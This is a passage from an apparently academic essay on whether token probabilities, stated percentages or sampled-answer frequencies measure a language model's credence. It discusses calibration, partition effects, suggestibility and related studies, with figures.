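*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) identified another problem with whole-string scores, using the early models GPT-2 and GPT-3. A model can express the same answer in many ways, and because these wordings share a fixed total of probability, a higher probability for one leaves less for the others. One example is a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", but a model is more likely to write "bathtub", which is not on the list. In another example, which asks for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 correctly scores "USA" above "Canada", but scores "Canada" higher when "U.S. of A." replaces "USA".

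The choice between synonyms can have a large effect. Suppose that "bathtub" has a probability of 0.30, "whirlpool bath" 0.05 and "puddle" 0.10, and treat the first two as synonyms. If the options are "bathtub" and "puddle", the bath gets 0.30/0.40, or 75%. If they are "whirlpool bath" and "puddle", it gets 0.05/0.15, or 33%. The log-odds differ by ln 6, or about 1.79. Complete reliance on the ignorance prior would produce the same shift if a question split one event into six, but here both questions have two options.

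Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic phrase, such as "the answer is". A rare wording has a small divisor, so its rarity counts against it less. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, the correction raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2% to 58.0%, while length normalisation gave 43.8%. But on HellaSwag, where the model chooses how a passage continues, the correction lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while length normalisation raised it to 77.2%. The corrected scores can be used to rank answers, but they cannot serve as credences because they can exceed one.

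Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when this competition cannot change the chosen answer. The competition can involve at most the probability that falls outside the listed options. If this remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two options, adding all of it to the second would not change the answer. In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10. If all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be only 0.45. For models trained to follow instructions, listing the options in the prompt and adding two worked examples ruled out any change of answer in at least 95% of cases.

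This condition preserves the ranking, but a credence must also have the right value. With the same figures, the probability of the bath could range from 0.55, if the remaining 0.10 belongs to the puddle, to 0.65, if it belongs to the bath. That range spans 0.42 in log-odds, more than the 0.35 shift from splitting an event in two at *a* = 0.5.

Listing the options reduces this uncertainty, but the list itself also affects the probabilities. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, Wiegreffe and colleagues showed models the answer choices without the question. This raised the total probability on those choices from about 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised the total by only 3 more points, although it raised accuracy by 12. The list therefore accounted for most of the total probability on the options, and the question mainly affected how the models divided it among them.

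### The pull toward frequent words

The general frequency of a word also affects its token probability. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, trace this to a single direction in the matrix that converts a model's final internal state into token scores. The position of the state along this direction gives a number, λ, which separates the model's output into two factors:

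P(token | context) ∝ f(token)^λ × L(token)

Here f is the token's frequency in a large collection of text (the unigram distribution), and L contains what the model takes from the context. Token frequency has its full effect at λ = 1 and no effect at λ = 0.

Liu and colleagues found this direction in models from four families, with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. In Llama models reading encyclopedia articles, λ was high at the start and fell as the text provided more clues. It jumped back up when the researchers spliced in a different article and stayed high when they shuffled the tokens, so it depends on the information in the text, not only on length. Larger models generally had a lower λ. In Llama-3.1-70B it fell below zero, and a negative λ favours rare words.

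A positive λ does not prove that word frequency distorts the output, since a frequent word is often the right one. Changing λ artificially is a better test. Multiplying λ by 0.65 removed 14.3% of the errors that a small Llama model made on school maths problems, but the improvement was statistically significant in only two of nine models.

The pull of a frequency prior depends on how the options are worded, whereas the ignorance prior's pull toward 1/n depends on how many there are. If one answer word is ten times as common as another and λ is 0.2, frequency adds 0.2 × ln 10, or 0.46, to the log-odds of the common word. Replacing the rare word with a synonym as common as the other word removes that advantage but doesn't affect the ignorance prior. If an option is split into two parts whose names are as common as the original name, and L divides equally between them, the frequency prior leaves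 their total probability unchanged, while the ignorance prior raises it.

In real questions, the number of options and the frequency of their names often change together. Unpacking "infection" into several rare diseases adds options but makes their names less common, so the two effects can partly cancel. A researcher who found no shift might wrongly conclude that neither effect was present. Yes-or-no questions avoid most of this problem because the answer words are the same in both versions. Word frequency can then affect the comparison only if the new description changes λ.

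### The same answer in different contexts

If token probabilities measure credence, they should not depend heavily on how a researcher introduces an answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (two from Mistral AI, two Qwen and one Llama). They gave each model four sets of questions, on trivia, science, common misconceptions and exam subjects, which made 20 combinations of model and question set with 734 to 1,155 questions each. For every question, the model wrote a short answer and stated the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the marking as right or wrong fixed, and recalculated the answer's length-normalised token score after different introductory texts.

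In the bare context, the model received only the question and the word "Answer:". In the original context, it received the full prompt, which asked for a best guess and a probability, and the answer followed the word "Guess:". The mean token score was 0.149 in the bare context and 0.732 in the original context. Compared with the share of correct answers, the mean score was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations in the bare context and too high in all 20 in the original context.

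The order of the answers also changed, which is more serious than a change in scale alone. Kim and Kang measured the ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The mean AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, and AUROC rose in every combination. Rescaling the scores could not have caused this, because AUROC depends only on their order.

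The stated probabilities had a mean AUROC of 0.702 in both contexts, so on average they ranked answers better than token scores did in one context and worse in the other. The better readout changed with the context in 13 of the 20 combinations, and in 8 of these the difference between the readouts exceeded statistical uncertainty in both contexts. The shift was at least as large in four models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. It was smaller and less consistent in base models, which have not been trained further for conversation.

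Competition between wordings probably explains part of the result. After a bare question, a chat model may answer in a full sentence, so a short answer gets a low score even if the model's credence in it is high.

Kim and Kang also tested two correct spellings of the same answer, this time measuring stated confidence. They placed an answer after "Guess:" and had the model write only the probability. On the trivia questions, the models stated 0.114 more confidence in the dataset's reference answer than in the first entry on its list of accepted alternatives. The difference was 0.152 when the two forms differed and practically zero when they were the same. The reference form matched the models' own correct answers in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the alternative, so familiar wording may have raised the stated number. Using stated probabilities instead of token scores would therefore not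 remove the influence of wording, though the test does not show which of the two is more sensitive to spelling.

### Fixing a standard context

Defenders of token probabilities can reply that every measurement needs standard conditions, and that researchers could agree on one prompt. Kim and Kang provide a way to check how much a standard prompt would help. They scored the same answers after four prompts, each with two possible words immediately before the answer. The table gives the means over the 20 combinations.

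| Prompt | Token score, "Answer:" | Token score, "Guess:" | AUROC, "Answer:" | AUROC, "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.185 | 0.229 | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.582 | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Full prompt without the request for a probability | 0.608 | 0.663 | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full prompt | 0.612 | 0.732 | 0.709 | 0.757 |

The reply works fairly well for ranking answers. When the prompt asks for a short guess, AUROC stays between 0.71 and 0.76. The score's size is less stable, with a mean that still ranges from 0.56 to 0.73. If a single answer's score changed by that much, its log-odds would shift by 0.76, more than twice the effect of splitting an event in two at *a* = 0.5. An agreed prompt would give researchers comparable numbers, but it would not show that those numbers are the right size to be credences.

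No prompt in these tests was neutral either. When a model gave different answers under the full prompt and the short instruction, the answer produced under each prompt scored higher than the other under that same prompt. The answer from the full prompt scored 0.318 higher than the other under the full prompt, but 0.121 lower under the short instruction.

Token scores for option letters were more stable. In a multiple-choice version of two question sets, changing the context moved AUROC by only 0.043 on average. The scores' calibration error, the average gap between score and accuracy, changed by 0.057 or less in four of the five models, but by 0.343 and 0.148 in Qwen3.5-9B. Both contexts in this version asked for a letter, which probably made the results more similar.

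Even with letters, a partition experiment has to change the prompt, because splitting an event changes the list of options. Some of the resulting shift in probability could come from the general sensitivity to text that Kim and Kang measured. A control question that rewords the options to a similar extent, without splitting any of them, could help separate this sensitivity from the effect of the partition. With yes-or-no questions, only the description of the event has to change, but whether their first-token probabilities obey the rules for complements and disjunctions is a separate empirical question.

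### Access to log-probabilities

Researchers can calculate token probabilities for any model they run themselves, but for commercial models they depend on what the provider returns. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities for Google's Gemini models on its cloud platform, Vertex AI. Users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that requests for log-probabilities from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun to fail. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, another user, J_Kvt, reported receiving none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although the older 2.5 Flash still returned them.

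OpenAI's models have similar restrictions. A post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for the GPT-5 series. According to a user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the restriction goes back to o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The user who started the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* could get log-probabilities from both models by turning reasoning off, though not when also requesting output in a fixed data format. These are users' reports about two companies that have since released newer models, so researchers need to check access for the specific model they plan to study.

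Turning reasoning off also changes what a researcher measures. When Google's service provides log-probabilities, it returns them only for the chosen token and its most likely alternatives. This may be enough to compare "yes" with "no", but not to add up every form of assent, as Hofweber and colleagues' full definition requires. Without log-probabilities, a researcher can use the frequency of one-word answers at a temperature of 1 instead, but this loses the fine resolution that made token probabilities attractive. In 100 replies, events with probabilities of 0.004 and 0.012 would produce on average 0.4 and 1.2 "yes" answers respectively, too few to distinguish the two probabilities.

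## The view that the stated number is the model's credence

The sentence "there is a 60% chance that she died of natural causes" is about her death, whereas a token probability is about the next word. The sentence means the same thing whether the model writes "60%" or "0.6", and the model can work out the number before writing it. On the strongest version of this view, a stated probability is a considered judgment that the model expresses as a person would. Researchers can also ask for a percentage when they can't get log-probabilities, though the case for stated probabilities doesn't depend on this convenience.

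Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, measured how much models' answers can improve when they work through the arithmetic. Four models, including Google's Gemma 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5, solved problems in which the figures in the text determine the correct probability. On problems that require Bayes' rule, the average error was 5.05 percentage points when the models answered directly and 0.76 when the prompt asked for arithmetic steps. Other problems came in two versions, one giving success rates and the other giving the same facts as failure rates. Direct answers to the two versions differed by 9.22 points on average, and the arithmetic steps reduced this difference to zero. The paper is a single-author preprint with many exploratory tests, so its results need replication, but this experiment was preregistered.

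Gemma accounted for almost all of the error in the direct answers to the success-and-failure problems, so the second result mostly describes one model. Still, it shows that reasoning can remove an effect of wording when a calculation settles the answer, though no such calculation exists for most real events.

### Calibration

The best-known argument for stated probabilities is based on their calibration. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared stated confidence with the models' conditional probabilities for their answers, using three sets of questions and early chat models that included ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated, often with about half the calibration error.

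Later comparisons disagree. Kim and Kang cite one study in which token probabilities did better on less common questions, and another in which agreement among sampled answers did better than stated confidence. In their own tests of small open models, calibration error averaged 0.433 for stated probabilities and about 0.31 for token scores, whether they read the scores after a bare question or the full prompt.

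*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) provides a closer comparison because it keeps the form of the question almost the same. The researchers showed a model a question and a candidate answer, then either asked for a percentage or read the token probability of "yes". Neither readout was consistently better calibrated. On 1,000 trivia questions, the average calibration error across four small open models was 0.30 for the percentages and 0.28 for the token probabilities. On claims from biographies, tested with two of these models, the percentages did better, at 0.40 against 0.48.

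Calibration is only indirect evidence about credence. An overconfident person still has degrees of belief, although they are inaccurate. A model that wrote "60%" after every answer would be perfectly calibrated if 60% of its answers were correct, even if it had assessed none of them.

### Round numbers

Models use only a small part of the percentage scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were correct. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, and 85% of the answers with that rating were correct. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that an earlier study by Xiong and colleagues found that stated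 confidence falls mostly between 80% and 100% and on multiples of five.

Rounding alone can look like a partition effect. Suppose a model has a consistent underlying estimate but writes the nearest multiple of five. It writes 10% for an event estimated at 9%, but if the question splits the event into three parts at 3% each, it writes 5% for each part, or 15% in total. The log-odds shift is 0.46, more than the shift from splitting an event in two at *a* = 0.5. The effect reverses for an event at 6% with parts at 2%, because the model writes 5% for the whole and 0% for each part. Rounding can also hide a real change. If unpacking an event raised the model's estimate from 93% to 96%, the model would write 95% both times, although the log-odds of its estimate had risen by 0.59.

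Dai and Wang's data don't show how coarsely models round small probabilities of events, because the data measure confidence in answers, which is usually high. In an example from Jhang, an OpenAI model gave a 2% probability to the statement that a keen birdwatcher drives a lorry for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club, so models can sometimes use finer values near zero.

Defenders can point out that people round too. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews research in which speakers choose round numbers for simplicity or to signal that they do not know the exact value, and listeners understand them as approximate. A model that says "95%" may likewise be honestly expressing a vague credence. But a number with this meaning should change when the scale changes, and Dai and Wang found that it often does not. When they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, so that 60 meant "no confidence",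 the models' answers still clustered near the top. Round numbers remained common even on irregular scales such as 0 to 73. Some of these values may therefore reflect writing habits, much as token probabilities favor frequent words.

The scale also affects the quality of the stated numbers. In Dai and Wang's tests, confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 separated correct answers from wrong ones better than confidence on the usual scale. On problems with known probabilities, Jhang found average errors 7 to 12 points larger on scales ending at 13 and 15 than on the scale ending at 100. The two studies' tasks and scales differ too much to show which scale is best, but a partition experiment should use the same one throughout.

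### Judging each claim alone

When a researcher asks about claims in separate prompts, a model may accept several that cannot all be true. Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute this to suggestibility, meaning that a claim's presence in the prompt raises the model's confidence in it, especially when the model has little information about the subject. For example, a model with little information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

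Their method, DINCo, tests for this with distractors, which are alternative answers that the model generates. The model rates its original answer and each distractor in a separate prompt, and the researchers add up the ratings. They use a second, smaller language model to reduce the weight of distractors that repeat one another or are compatible with the original answer.

In one of their examples, the question is how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. GPT-4.1 answered two, but the correct answer is three. When prompted separately about each number from one to ten, it stated 80% confidence for five and for ten, and 100% for each of the other eight. These confidences summed to 9.56 after the small adjustment for overlap.

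This is subadditivity under separate questioning. The ten answers exclude one another, and together they make up the event that he served for between one and ten years. The model's numbers for the ten answers total 956%, but it could give the whole event at most 100%. The example does not show an unpacking effect, though, because the description of the event never changed.

A pull toward 50% could not produce a total this large. Coherent probabilities for ten exclusive answers sum to at most 1, and ten answers of 50% sum to 5, so a mixture of the two can't sum to more than 5. The model must tend to accept the claims. Support theory could also account for inflated answers, but it requires the probabilities of a claim and its negation to sum to 1. If the tendency to accept claims is the cause, the model might also give a high probability to "he did not serve for two years". Asking about both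 the claim and its negation would help separate the explanations.

The mufti example is an extreme case. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested the open model Qwen3-8B more broadly, on 1,000 trivia questions with ten candidate answers each, this time using the token probability of "yes". The ten probabilities added up to more than one for a substantial share of the questions that the model answered correctly, and their sum was higher on average for those it got wrong. They found the same trend with GPT-4.1 on a harder set of questions. Wrong answers are only a rough sign of ignorance, but the pattern fits their hypothesis. Token probabilities also have this problem when the model is asked about each candidate separately, so the result does not by itself favour either readout.

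Kim and Kang found similar behaviour in stated probabilities when they supplied the answers to the models. On average, the correct answer got only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. The two answers got the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the correct one got less in 22%. The models did not accept every answer, however, since those that belonged to a different question got an average confidence of 0.183.

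High totals do not seem to come from a general habit of writing high numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) had 19 models put numbers on probability words, one word at a time. The averages for opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely" summed to between 91 and 100, which is slightly too low if anything. The experiment was about the meanings of words rather than events, so it only rules out the simplest version of this explanation.

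Wang and Stengel-Eskin also note that suggestibility may not be strictly irrational. If people tend to ask about claims that have some plausibility, being asked about a claim is weak evidence that it is true. Each prompt then gives the model different information, so its answers need not form a single distribution. But on this view the stated number is the model's credence in a claim given that someone has asked about it, and the defence could not justify 100% confidence in each of eight incompatible answers.

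### Dividing by the total

Wang and Stengel-Eskin correct for suggestibility by dividing the confidence in the original answer by the total of the stated confidences, if that total exceeds one. They assume that the model has a coherent latent confidence and that the prompt multiplies it by a factor β, which is about the same for all the competing claims. Because the latent confidences sum to one, the stated confidences then sum to β.

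The table gives their results for stated percentages on the trivia questions. AUROC again measures how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones.

| Model | Calibration error, as stated | Calibration error, after division | AUROC, as stated | AUROC, after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.310 | 0.232 | 0.791 | 0.870 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.364 | 0.069 | 0.697 | 0.812 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.226 | 0.183 | 0.773 | 0.825 |
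| Gemma-3-4B | 0.311 | 0.267 | 0.731 | 0.787 |

Both measures improved in all four models. Rescaling alone cannot change AUROC, so the totals must contain information about which answers are wrong. On the biographies, calibration error fell in both models, from 0.327 to 0.181 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.482 to 0.090 in Gemma-3-4B, but AUROC in Qwen3-8B fell from 0.749 to 0.693. The full DINCo method averages the corrected confidence with the frequency of the answer in repeated samples. This further reduced the average calibration error on the trivia questions, from 0.19 to 0.11.

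These improvements do not show that the corrected number is a latent credence. In the mufti example, the correction lowers the confidence in "two years" from 100% to 10%, which is the ignorance prior for ten options. If the researchers had used only the first four of the nine distractors, the total would have been about 4.8 and the corrected confidence 21%. When a model accepts nearly every claim, the corrected number depends mostly on how many claims the researcher included.

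The assumption about β also fails for broad enough claims. If β were 9.56 for the claim that he served for between one and ten years, as it is for the separate numbers, the stated probability would be far above 100%. The factor must therefore be smaller for broad claims than for narrow ones. Dividing by the total can make the probabilities of a set of competing answers coherent, but they still depend on the partition.

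### One prompt or several

Joint questioning seems to offer a simpler solution, because the model assigns its numbers with the alternatives in context. Tian and colleagues, for example, prompt the model for several guesses with a probability for each. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites evidence that this reduces calibration error. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's trivia tests, a list of ten guesses had a lower error than a stated percentage for a single answer in the Llama and Gemma models, but a higher error in both Qwen models. Asking about each answer separately and dividing each number by the total gave a lower average error than the list (0.19 against 0.32), although the list did slightly better in Llama and Gemma.

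Jhang compared joint and separate requests more directly in another preregistered experiment. The same four models gave probabilities for three mutually exclusive and exhaustive options in problems with known correct probabilities. One prompt asked for all three probabilities and required them to total 100%, and another asked for all three without this requirement. In a third condition, each option had its own prompt. For every option, the model wrote several estimates with weights, and Jhang used the weighted average.

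| Request | Average total | Error, as stated | Error, after division by the total | Highest-rated option correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, must total 100% | 102.6% | 9.05 points | 8.67 points | 77.7% |
| Joint, no required total | 101.1% | 7.63 points | 7.40 points | 81.6% |
| Separate | 100.3% | 8.44 points | 6.96 points | 80.1% |

After division, the errors were significantly smaller without the required total than with it, by 1.27 points for the joint request and 1.71 points for the separate ones. Those two conditions did not differ significantly from each other, and none of the differences in the last column were significant.

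The average total of 100.3% under separate questioning is far below the 956% in the mufti example. The three-option problems supplied the information needed for an answer, while GPT-4.1 probably did not know how long the mufti had served. This difference is consistent with suggestibility growing with ignorance, although the models and the number of options also differed. Even though the average was close to 100%, many individual totals must have been too high or too low, because dividing by the total reduced the error of the separate answers by 1.48 points, compared with less than 0.4 for either joint request.

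Jhang also tested commercial models on 20 character sketches. Each sketch came with two statements, such as "this person drives a lorry" and "this person belongs to a birdwatching club", and the models judged the probability of each statement and of their conjunction. A conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts. Asking for these judgments together rather than separately lowered the conjunction relative to its less likely part by 2.5 points in GPT-6.1 Sol, 2.3 in Claude Sonnet 5.5, and about 3.4 in Gemini 3.8 Flash at two settings.

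All four differences were statistically significant but smaller than five points, the threshold Jhang had set in advance for a meaningful effect. In Sonnet and one of the Gemini settings, conjunctions already received a lower probability, on average, than their less likely part when the questions were asked separately. In these cases, the further drop when the questions were asked together is evidence that asking them together changes the number, not that it corrects an average error.

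### The objection from arithmetic

Wang and Stengel-Eskin object that coherent joint estimates are little evidence of coherent beliefs, because a model that sees every option can make its numbers add up to 100% by simple arithmetic. If it writes 45% for A and 35% for B, it can get 20% for C by subtraction, whatever the evidence for C.

Jhang's three-option experiment partly supports this objection. Requiring the estimates to total 100% made them less accurate, so the resulting coherence was not a sign of better judgment. But when each prompt covered only one option, the totals still averaged almost exactly 100%, even though the models could not have adjusted their answers to one another. They probably worked out each probability from the facts in the problem. That is also arithmetic, but it uses the evidence, whereas subtracting from 100% uses only the other estimates.

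Defenders of stated probabilities can also reply that people correct themselves deliberately. Suppose a doctor gives three competing diagnoses probabilities of 70%, 50% and 20%, notices that they total 140%, and revises them. Her colleagues will treat the revised figures as her opinion, even though she needed arithmetic to find the mistake. We accept that people can form beliefs by deliberating, and it would be odd to hold a model to a stricter standard.

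The strength of this reply depends on how the doctor corrects her numbers. If she divides each one by the total, she gets 50%, 36% and 14%, and the odds between the diagnoses stay the same. If she reconsiders the evidence, she may realise that one symptom had made her overrate the second diagnosis, and settle on 70%, 15% and 15%. Only the second correction uses her medical knowledge. Researchers could test models for the same difference by checking whether the odds between options change when a model corrects its total, and whether the changes make the numbers more accurate.

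Her new opinion should also last, so she should not return to 50% if a colleague asks about the second diagnosis an hour later. If a model has no memory between conversations, a correction in one does not affect its answer in the next. Within a conversation, a researcher could test whether the corrected number carries over to differently worded questions and to the model's choices.

Correcting the numbers within one list, however carefully, does not remove partition dependence. A model might give B 60% when B is listed as one option and a total of 70% when B is split into two, in lists that both sum to 100%. The inconsistency appears only when the lists are compared, and the model produces each one separately. A researcher could show the model both partitions and ask it to reconcile them, and a defender of the view could reasonably call the result the model's considered judgment. The credence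 would then be the number the model gives after that particular course of reflection, rather than the first number it states.

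## The view that the frequency of sampled answers is the model's credence

Suppose a model answers the question "What did she die of?" 100 times, each time in a new conversation, and names a natural cause in 60 of the replies. That 60% measures what the model does and, unlike a stated percentage, doesn't require the model to estimate its own uncertainty. If the model reasons before it answers, the frequency reflects the reasoning in all the replies. Anyone who can send the model a question can measure the frequency, even if the provider returns no log-probabilities.

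Under some conditions, these frequencies predict well how often the model is right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 replies to each trivia or maths question, at a temperature of 1, from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured a model's confidence as the share of its replies that gave its most common answer. Base models that answered without reasoning were well calibrated in nearly every test, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones.

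Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by how base models are trained. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that comes next. If a model gave its most probable answers a probability of 70% but only 60% of them were correct, lowering the probability of every wording of those answers would improve its predictions. Training should produce such a simple improvement if the model can predict which answer it will give before generating it. They prove one step of this argument and support the others with weaker results and experiments. The argument does not cover chat models trained by reinforcement learning, or models that reach an answer by reasoning and could not have predicted it beforehand.

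### Grouping the answers after sampling

To count answers to an open question, a researcher has to decide which replies give the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced a method for this, called semantic clustering, in *Semantic Uncertainty*. They sampled several replies and used a second, smaller model to compare them in pairs. They grouped two replies together if each implied the other in the context of the question. A group's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities. In their example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, so the Paris group has probability 0.9.

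They wanted to measure uncertainty with entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is zero when all the probability is in one group and grows as it spreads out. Grouping the two Paris answers lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33, because most of the model's uncertainty was about how to phrase its answer.

Current versions of the method differ in how they compare and count the answers. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes *cluster-assignment entropy*, which replaces the summed probabilities with each group's share of the answers and so needs no log-probabilities. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by the distance between numerical representations of their meaning. The related method in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses a threshold that determines how similar answers must be to share a group. A low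 threshold groups only the closest answers, and a high one merges answers into broader concepts.

Grouping also solves the problem that overlapping answers cause for whole-string token scores. In the earlier example, a researcher who counts "cancer" (25%), "heart disease" (20%) and "natural causes" (10%) as natural causes gets a total of 55%.

The best argument for using frequencies when the partition matters is that the researcher groups the replies after the model has answered. Each reply belongs to exactly one group, so if the researcher merges two groups, the new frequency is the sum of the old ones. The model answers without being shown the partition, so the partition cannot push the frequencies toward 1/n for the researcher's n groups or raise an event's frequency by listing its parts separately.

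This additivity comes from counting, though, and would hold even if the model had answered at random. It also holds only within one set of replies to one question. Asking "Did she die of natural or unnatural causes?" would produce a new set, in which the frequency of natural causes could be different. "What did she die of?" may itself suggest a partition into specific causes, much as asking which day will be hottest leads people to think of seven days.

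### Ten answers and four partitions

The choice of groups still affects any result that depends on more than the frequency of one fixed event. Suppose a model answers "What did she die of?" ten times, giving "a heart attack" twice and "myocardial infarction", "lung cancer", "cancer", "pneumonia", "a car accident", "a car crash", "a fall" and "drowning" once each. The table groups these invented answers in four ways, treating the last four as accidents.

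| Grouping | Groups | Most common group | Its share | Entropy | All natural causes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 9 | A heart attack | 20% | 2.16 | 60% |
| Same meaning | 7 | A heart attack | 30% | 1.83 | 60% |
| Type of cause | 4 | An accident | 40% | 1.28 | 60% |
| Natural or unnatural | 2 | Natural causes | 60% | 0.67 | 60% |

The last column never changes, as additivity requires. But from the same ten replies, a researcher could report the model's "answer" as a heart attack with 30% confidence, an accident with 40% or natural causes with 60%, depending on how they group the replies. Nakkiran and colleagues define calibration relative to a rule for grouping answers, so a model can be well calibrated under one rule and badly calibrated under another.

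Grouping answers by meaning also leaves difficult cases. Lung cancer implies cancer, but cancer does not imply lung cancer, so Kuhn and colleagues' test puts the two answers in different groups. Each reply then falls into one group, even though the events overlap. If the researcher wants the probability of lung cancer, the estimate could be anywhere from 10% to 20%, depending on what the model meant by "cancer". A researcher can always merge groups, but can split one only if its answers are specific enough.

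Automatic grouping adds errors. Kuhn and colleagues checked their classifier by hand and found that it judged equivalence correctly for 92.7% of answers on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. In a different test, *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports agreement of only about 0.8 between automatic and human groupings. *Position* (2026) points out that splitting one consistent answer into several groups makes a model look more uncertain than it is.

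### Three quantities called sampling

Researchers use the word "sampling" for three measurements that can give very different results. The figures below are invented.

| Quantity | Question sent 100 times | Replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of a category | "What did she die of?" | 60 name a natural cause | 60% |
| Frequency of "yes" | "Did she die of natural causes?" | 97 answer "yes" | 97% |
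| Average stated percentage | "What is the probability that she died of natural causes?" | Percentages from 50% to 70% | 61% |

A model with an underlying estimate of about 60% could produce all three results. It might give specific answers in proportion to that estimate, but answer "yes" to almost any claim to which it assigns a probability above 50%.

The argument from grouping applies only to the frequency of a category. When a researcher counts "yes" answers, the question already specifies the event, and each part of the event needs its own question, so the frequencies of the parts need not add up to the frequency of the whole. The average of repeated percentages is a stated probability. More repetitions make the estimate of that average more precise, but they do not remove any influence that the wording has on every reply.

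### Models that always choose the likelier option

Counting answers can measure degrees of uncertainty only if the answers vary, and chat models often give the same answer every time. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a set probability and "0" otherwise, and sent each prompt 100 times. With a target of 45%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" only twice. At 49%, the models answered "0" almost every time, and above 50% they switched to "1". Raising Gemini's temperature to its maximum of 2 made almost no difference.

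The target outweighed even strong preferences for particular words. Gemini chose "sun" over "moon" in 98% of replies when the target was 50% for each word, but never chose "sun" when its target was 49% and the prompt listed "sun" first.

The models failed in this way even when they had worked out the right probabilities. In one problem, a fragment of genetic material matched two genes equally well, and 1,000 earlier fragments had come from gene A and 1,500 from gene B. The task was to assign the fragment so that the overall results would reflect the true proportions. Five models reasoned correctly that they should answer "A" 40% of the time, but then almost always answered "B".

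Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same gap between stated and sampled probabilities in an older model, GPT-4o. The model gave answer A in all 200 replies when asked to give A 70% of the time and B 30%, but it correctly gave 0.70 and 0.30 when asked to describe the distribution in a single reply.

### The size of the exponent

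In the power rule introduced earlier, this behaviour means a power *a* far above 1. Jang and colleagues found that the log-odds between GPT-4o's two most likely options exceeded 14 for some targets, while a 70/30 target corresponds to log-odds of only 0.85. They calculate that reducing the log-odds from 14 to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2.

A power of 17 would make frequencies very sensitive to the partition. An event with an underlying estimate of 70% would get nearly 100% of the samples if listed as one option, 96% if split into two equal options, and 4% if split into three. The share drops with three options because each has an estimate of only 23%, which is less than the alternative's 30%.

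Gemini answered "1" in two of 100 replies when the target was 45%, which implies a power of about 19. At a target of 49%, the same power would produce "1" in about 32% of replies, but when Gemini chose between words at that target, it never chose the less likely one. Even a power of 19 may therefore understate the effect, since Gemini's behaviour was closer to always choosing the likelier option than to any fixed power.

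The power rule cannot explain some errors. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) described a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads to a small Qwen model and asked for one flip. The model gave "Heads" a probability of 67.8%. No positive power can raise a probability from below 50% to above it, so something else must have raised this one. It may have been a habit of answering "heads", since GPT-4o did so 85% of the time when Jang and colleagues asked it to flip a coin. Arabi and colleagues then trained the Qwen model to match target distributions, which reduced the probability of "Heads" to 4.1%, still about eight times the target.

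Training for conversation seems to make the problem worse. Jang and colleagues measured how much probability one open model, OLMo-2, put on the wrong options before this training and after each of its three stages. The average rose from 24% in the base model to 32%, 41% and 44%. Continued training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect in a Qwen model.

### Uncertainty that nobody told the model to reproduce

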